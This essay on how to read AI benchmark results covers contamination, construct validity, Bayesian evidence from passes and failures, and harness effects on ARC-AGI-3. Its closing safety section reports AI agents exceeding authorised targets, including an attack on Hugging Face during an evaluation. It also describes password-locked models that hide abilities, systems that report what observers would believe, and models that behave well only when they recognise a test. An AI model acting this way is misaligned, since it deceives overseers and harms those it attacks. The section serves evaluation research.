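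Whether contamination matters depends on what the test is for. If an examiner wants to find out whether a model knows that Vienna is the capital of Austria, it does not matter that the model read this somewhere, since that is how most people know it too. But if she wants to find out whether the model can do arithmetic, an answer it remembers is not evidence that it can.

Training on similar questions has a weaker effect than training on the test questions themselves. According to ARC Prize, the non-profit organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, OpenAI said it had trained an early version of its o3 model on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. ARC Prize takes its top scores from hidden tasks (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), so this was more like practising on old exam papers than seeing the exam. Still, someone who has practised on hundreds of puzzles by the same designers needs less ingenuity to solve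 the next one.

When testers replace old questions with secret ones, a fall in scores is hard to interpret. Artificial Analysis did this with its index of model abilities in October 2026, and the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of per cent overnight, as the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny reported in *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*. Their developers may have trained them on material close to the old questions. But many of the new tasks were also deliberately ambiguous, so the models may have been worse at that kind of task. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by making their new questions as similar to the old ones as possible.

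### Whether a test measures what its name says

Even if nobody has seen the questions and no shortcut is available, a test called "reasoning" might measure something else, such as how well a model follows complicated instructions. The test would then lack what psychologists call construct validity, which is the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about what the test is supposed to measure.

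Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined 445 benchmarks for language models, taken from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 experts recorded how each benchmark defined its subject, chose its questions and scored the answers. They found that:

- 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
- 12% took their questions entirely from whatever dataset was readily available, and another 27% did so in part.
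- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 53% offered some evidence of construct validity.
- 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

These figures depend partly on who classified the papers. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 16% is probably among the more reliable figures, because checking whether a paper reports any uncertainty takes less judgement than deciding whether a definition is contested.

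Using a set of questions because it is convenient can distort a result without anyone noticing. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that people can handle by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on these problems would not predict its performance with larger numbers, which language models struggle with. An evaluator could report the score accurately and still be wrong to call it a measure of mathematical ability.

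One way to check a test's validity is to compare it with other tests. Scores on a reasoning test should correlate closely with scores on other reasoning tests (convergent validity) and less closely with scores on tests of something different (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. The checks can show that a test's name is misleading, but not that the test measures knowledge, since several tests might all reward the same shortcut. The potemkin experiments showed that a test of definitions may not measure whether a model can use a concept, and Kearney and colleagues argued similarly against treating accurate predictions as a measure of knowledge.

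### How much a pass should change our minds

Suppose an engineer buys a used delivery robot and can't inspect its program. She thinks it is equally likely to have a general model of the building, such as a list of doors, or a shortcut, such as a stored series of turns. She estimates that a robot with a general model completes the usual delivery 95% of the time and a robot with a shortcut 80% of the time. After she watches it succeed once, the probability that it has a general model is

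(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.54

She has learned very little, because a robot with a shortcut would probably have succeeded too.

She then shuts a door on the route. She expects a robot with a general model to cope 90% of the time and one with a shortcut 20% of the time, since some shortcuts happen to work here, such as turning round after a bump and going the other way. If the robot succeeds again, the probability rises to

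(0.5 × 0.95 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.84

This calculation assumes that the two results are independent given each hypothesis, meaning that if she knew which kind of robot she had, the first result would not help her predict the second.

The assumption is easy to violate. If the engineer watched ten ordinary deliveries and treated them as independent, the probability of a general model would appear to rise to 0.85, slightly more than after the test with the shut door. But a robot that has stored the right turns will make the same turns every time, so the last nine successes add almost no evidence. Benchmarks with thousands of similar questions have the same problem. The extra questions make the score more precise, but they don't help rule out a shortcut that works on all of them.

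### When failure does not show ignorance

In "Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons" (2020), Chaz Firestone, a psychologist who studies perception, argued that researchers who compare people with machines often mistake a limit on performance for a lack of competence. He used "competence" in Chomsky's sense, to mean what a system knows. Firestone recommended "species-fair" comparisons, for which researchers can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it.

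One of his examples concerns networks that label images. Some of them confidently label a pattern as an animal or an object when people see only television static. Part of this apparent difference in how they see comes from the way each has to answer. The network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, which doesn't include "static that looks a bit like a robin". When researchers gave people a choice of labels and asked which one a machine had picked, people chose correctly more often than chance would predict. The original comparison therefore exaggerated how much people and networks differ, though this result doesn't show that they see alike.

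Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin gave a more general account in "What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?" (2024). They propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to try. Tolman's unfed rats fit this account well because they would have taken the short way through the maze if they had wanted to reach the end. One lucky success does not establish a capability, and a failure counts against one only if the model was trying.

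It is less clear what trying means for a program. A language model given the start of a careless student's essay may continue it with careless mistakes, because those are the most likely text to come next. The mistakes wouldn't be good evidence that the model doesn't know the right answers. Evaluators therefore use elicitation, which means prompts, tools and training that get a system to show what it can do. But the training must not teach the system the thing being tested, which fine-tuning apparently did in the simulations of exploding stars.

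The engineer's robot shows why failures need this care. Suppose a slippery floor causes half of the deliveries that would have succeeded with the door shut to fail, whichever kind of robot she has. A robot with a general model then succeeds 45% of the time, and one with a shortcut succeeds 10% of the time. The table gives the probability that the robot has a general model after it has made one ordinary delivery and then passed or failed the test with the shut door. In the last row, the previous owner trained the robot on this test, so even a robot with a shortcut passes 90% of the time.

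| Conditions of the test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| Slippery floor | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Robot trained on this test | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The slippery floor cuts both robots' chances of success by the same proportion, which makes a failure much less informative without changing how informative a pass is. After a failure, an evaluator should therefore look for obstacles unrelated to the knowledge in question, and after a pass, for ways the system could have passed without that knowledge.

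### Separating learning from the task

A different approach is to change what a test rewards. In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), François Chollet argued that developers can buy any level of skill at a given task with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead. For one task, and leaving out his weights and averages, the measure is

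efficiency = GD / (P + E)

Generalisation difficulty (GD) is the share of the shortest program for the task that the best solution to the training examples doesn't supply. P is the share of that program built into the system, and E is the relevant information the system gained from experience. Suppose two robots reach the same skill at a task with a GD of 0.5. One had little built in (P = 0.1) and learned the rest (E = 0.4), so its efficiency is 1. The other came with most of a floor plan (P = 0.8) and learned a little (E = 0.2), so its efficiency is 0.5.

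No general procedure can find the shortest program for a task, so researchers can't apply the formula directly. Chollet's ARC puzzles approximate it by giving only a few examples of each rule and assuming only basic notions such as objects and counting. He was also defining intelligence rather than knowledge, and a taxi driver who took 30 years to learn a city knows it as well as one who took two. His measure is useful here as a reminder that a high score may come from what the developers built in or from extensive practice.

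Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, designed a test of what an agent has learned about one environment. In their procedure, WorldTest, the agent first explores without any reward. It can return to the starting position whenever it wants, which lets it repeat an experiment, and it decides when to stop. The testers then put it in a changed version of the environment and give it a goal. They write this step as

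τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H)

where M is the original environment, ξ is a question drawn at random, M′ is the changed environment, R is the scoring rule and H is the number of steps allowed. Like the inductive bias probe, the test needs no access to the inside of the agent.

They used it to build AutumnBench, which has 43 small worlds of moving objects on a grid and three tasks for each. In one task, the agent watches a sequence with parts hidden and fills in what is missing from the last picture. In another, it has to notice when the world's rules change. In the third, it has to plan a series of actions that produces a given arrangement. In the building with four rooms, the agent might have to say where a parcel is after watching part of a delivery, notice when a door starts to stick, and find a route to D.

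Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five leading AI models, and the people did substantially better. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how people and models explored and revised their beliefs. Before exploring, the agents also learned which type of task would follow, though not the details, so they could look for what that task required. An agent with a good model of the environment would still fail the planning task if it planned poorly. Using three tasks helps identify such an agent, since one that notices changes and fills in missing pictures but can't plan probably has a model it can't use well.

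### ARC-AGI-3

The gap between people and AI in unfamiliar environments narrowed quickly in 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of turn-based games on a coloured grid that come without instructions. A player has to discover what each action does, what counts as winning and how to win. People can solve all the games.

The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a human baseline. According to the news site The Decoder, a system that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline scores 1% rather than 10%. A system can therefore score very low because it can't solve the levels or because it takes many extra actions to solve them. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games.

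These are the main results on games that ARC Prize has not published:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March, rescored in April | ARC Prize's standard one | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | ARC Prize's standard one | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | ARC Prize's standard one | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | ARC Prize's standard one | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

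Models' early failures on ARC-AGI-3 looked like ignorance. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* studied 160 replays by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In one kind of failure, which it called "true local effect, false world model", a model saw what an action did but formed a mistaken theory of the game.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives another reason for such failures. The harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, the same model scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text.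 Its failures under the original harness were therefore poor evidence of ignorance.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but Chollet largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

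The choice of harness mattered even more for Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the standard harness, where the model decides which notes to carry forward, with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long records. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with no reasoning. Astra could evidently work out these games, but the standard harness often prevented it from showing this.

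With the adapter and the most reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The baseline is the median for people who completed the level. This is strong evidence that Astra learns such games from little experience, but it measures effort only in actions. The count leaves out the possible moves a program considers before making one, and there can be a huge number of these. In Firestone's terms, the comparison is fair in how much of the game each player saw, but not in how much each could think.

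ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. But the result does show that a leading model can learn an unfamiliar environment by exploring it, though in March it was reasonable to think none could.

### Whether the model or the whole system knows

The two scores for Astra raise the question of what has the knowledge. The Provider Adapter came with no facts about the games and only kept a record. Everything Astra used to win a particular game came from its own play or its earlier training. Nothing it learns during a game changes the network, so if someone deletes the record, Astra has to discover the rules again. The network therefore supplies the ability to find out how a game works, while knowledge of a particular game belongs to the network and the record together. The delivery robot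 is similar, because its search routine has no information about the building without the list of doors.

A harness can also contain knowledge that its builders put there. The Decoder reports that one hand-built harness helped a model score 97.1% in a familiar environment and 0% in an unfamiliar one. If we credit the whole system with knowing the familiar game, we should add that people supplied this knowledge and that the score is weak evidence of what the system could learn for itself.

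Knowledge is harder to attribute when the model writes part of its own harness. When it could run code, Astra created separate tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. Tycho, an independent system, can pass a tested, executable model of the game to another component for planning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho at 100% on the public games, though ARC Prize leaves it to the community to validate such results. In these cases the world model is a program that anyone can read and correct in one place, and an evaluator who looked only inside the network might miss it.

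Testers can find out what each part contributes by changing one part at a time. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so that difference came from the models. Many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which mixes a change of model with a change of harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had made this mistake. Testers should also try the same model and harness on new games. Strands Agents, an agent software company, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 using the company's own harness. We would need a result on games that nobody who worked on the harness had seen to know how much of the increase over 30.16% would carry over to new games. ARC Prize uses hidden games in its competition for the same reason, and one entrant found that results on the public games did not predict the official ranking well.

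### Safety assessments

Misreading a test result matters most when people use it to decide whether a system is safe. A system may know things that it leaves out of its answers. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this as the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge". In their example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The system may have represented the theft in order to predict the video, but its owner sees only a diamond.

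The owner could train the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases where people know the answer. This could produce a system that reports what it has represented about the vault, or one that works out and reports what a person watching the video would believe. Both would answer every training question correctly, because people can only mark answers in cases they understand. Their answers would differ when someone fools the camera, which is when the owner needs the truth. In the terms of the robot example, both hypotheses make a correct answer equally likely, so no number of correct answers on such questions can raise the probability that the system is reporting what it knows.

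Researchers could instead read the network's internal activity, but a probe trained on the same questions can fail in the same way, by detecting what people would believe. Researchers would need some other reason to prefer one explanation, such as knowing how the system computes its answers.

A system can also hide an ability. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples, without the password, often restored the full ability. This is encouraging for evaluators, because so few examples could hardly have taught the skill from scratch. But the researchers had hidden the ability themselves and knew what to look for. A safety assessment that finds no dangerous ability should therefore describe how hard the testers tried to bring one out.

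Good behaviour in a test may also fail to carry over to ordinary use. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and Astra 0% of the time. That is a large improvement, but a model that breaks a limit in 3% of runs would have about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without breaking one, and an agent in wide use may carry out millions of tasks. Astra might also have learned a shortcut, such as respecting limits only in situations that resemble the incident.

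Some models can tell when they are being tested. This makes another shortcut possible, because a model could pass the tests it recognises by behaving well only during them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety documents for that model, awareness of being tested is much higher in Argon than before, and the evidence is mixed on how much it affects the results. Evaluators can respond by making tests look more like ordinary work and by checking how the model behaves in actual use.

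### What to report besides a score

A score is much more useful when the evaluator also states the claim it is meant to support. "This robot can deliver parcels from A to C" needs different evidence from "this robot knows the building". The evaluator should also describe what the system had to work with, including the harness, any training on similar tasks, and any facts about the environment that people put into either. The evaluator should report results on familiar and altered tasks separately, because the difference between them matters most and an average would hide it. Bean and colleagues also recommend an estimate of uncertainty. For failures, the evaluator should report which obstacles the testers ruled out and what happened when they gave the system more help.

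Such a report on the used delivery robot might read, "The robot made 200 of 200 deliveries from A to C on its usual route. With one door shut, it made 17 of 20. Two of the three failures happened on a wet floor, and the robot succeeded both times when we dried the floor and tried again. We had not sent it to D earlier in our tests, but it made 9 of 10 deliveries there. The seller could not tell us whether it had been trained in this building. We did not move any signs, so we don't know whether it reads them or remembers where the doors are." An owner who plans to renovate the building would learn more from the last two sentences than from the 200 deliveries.
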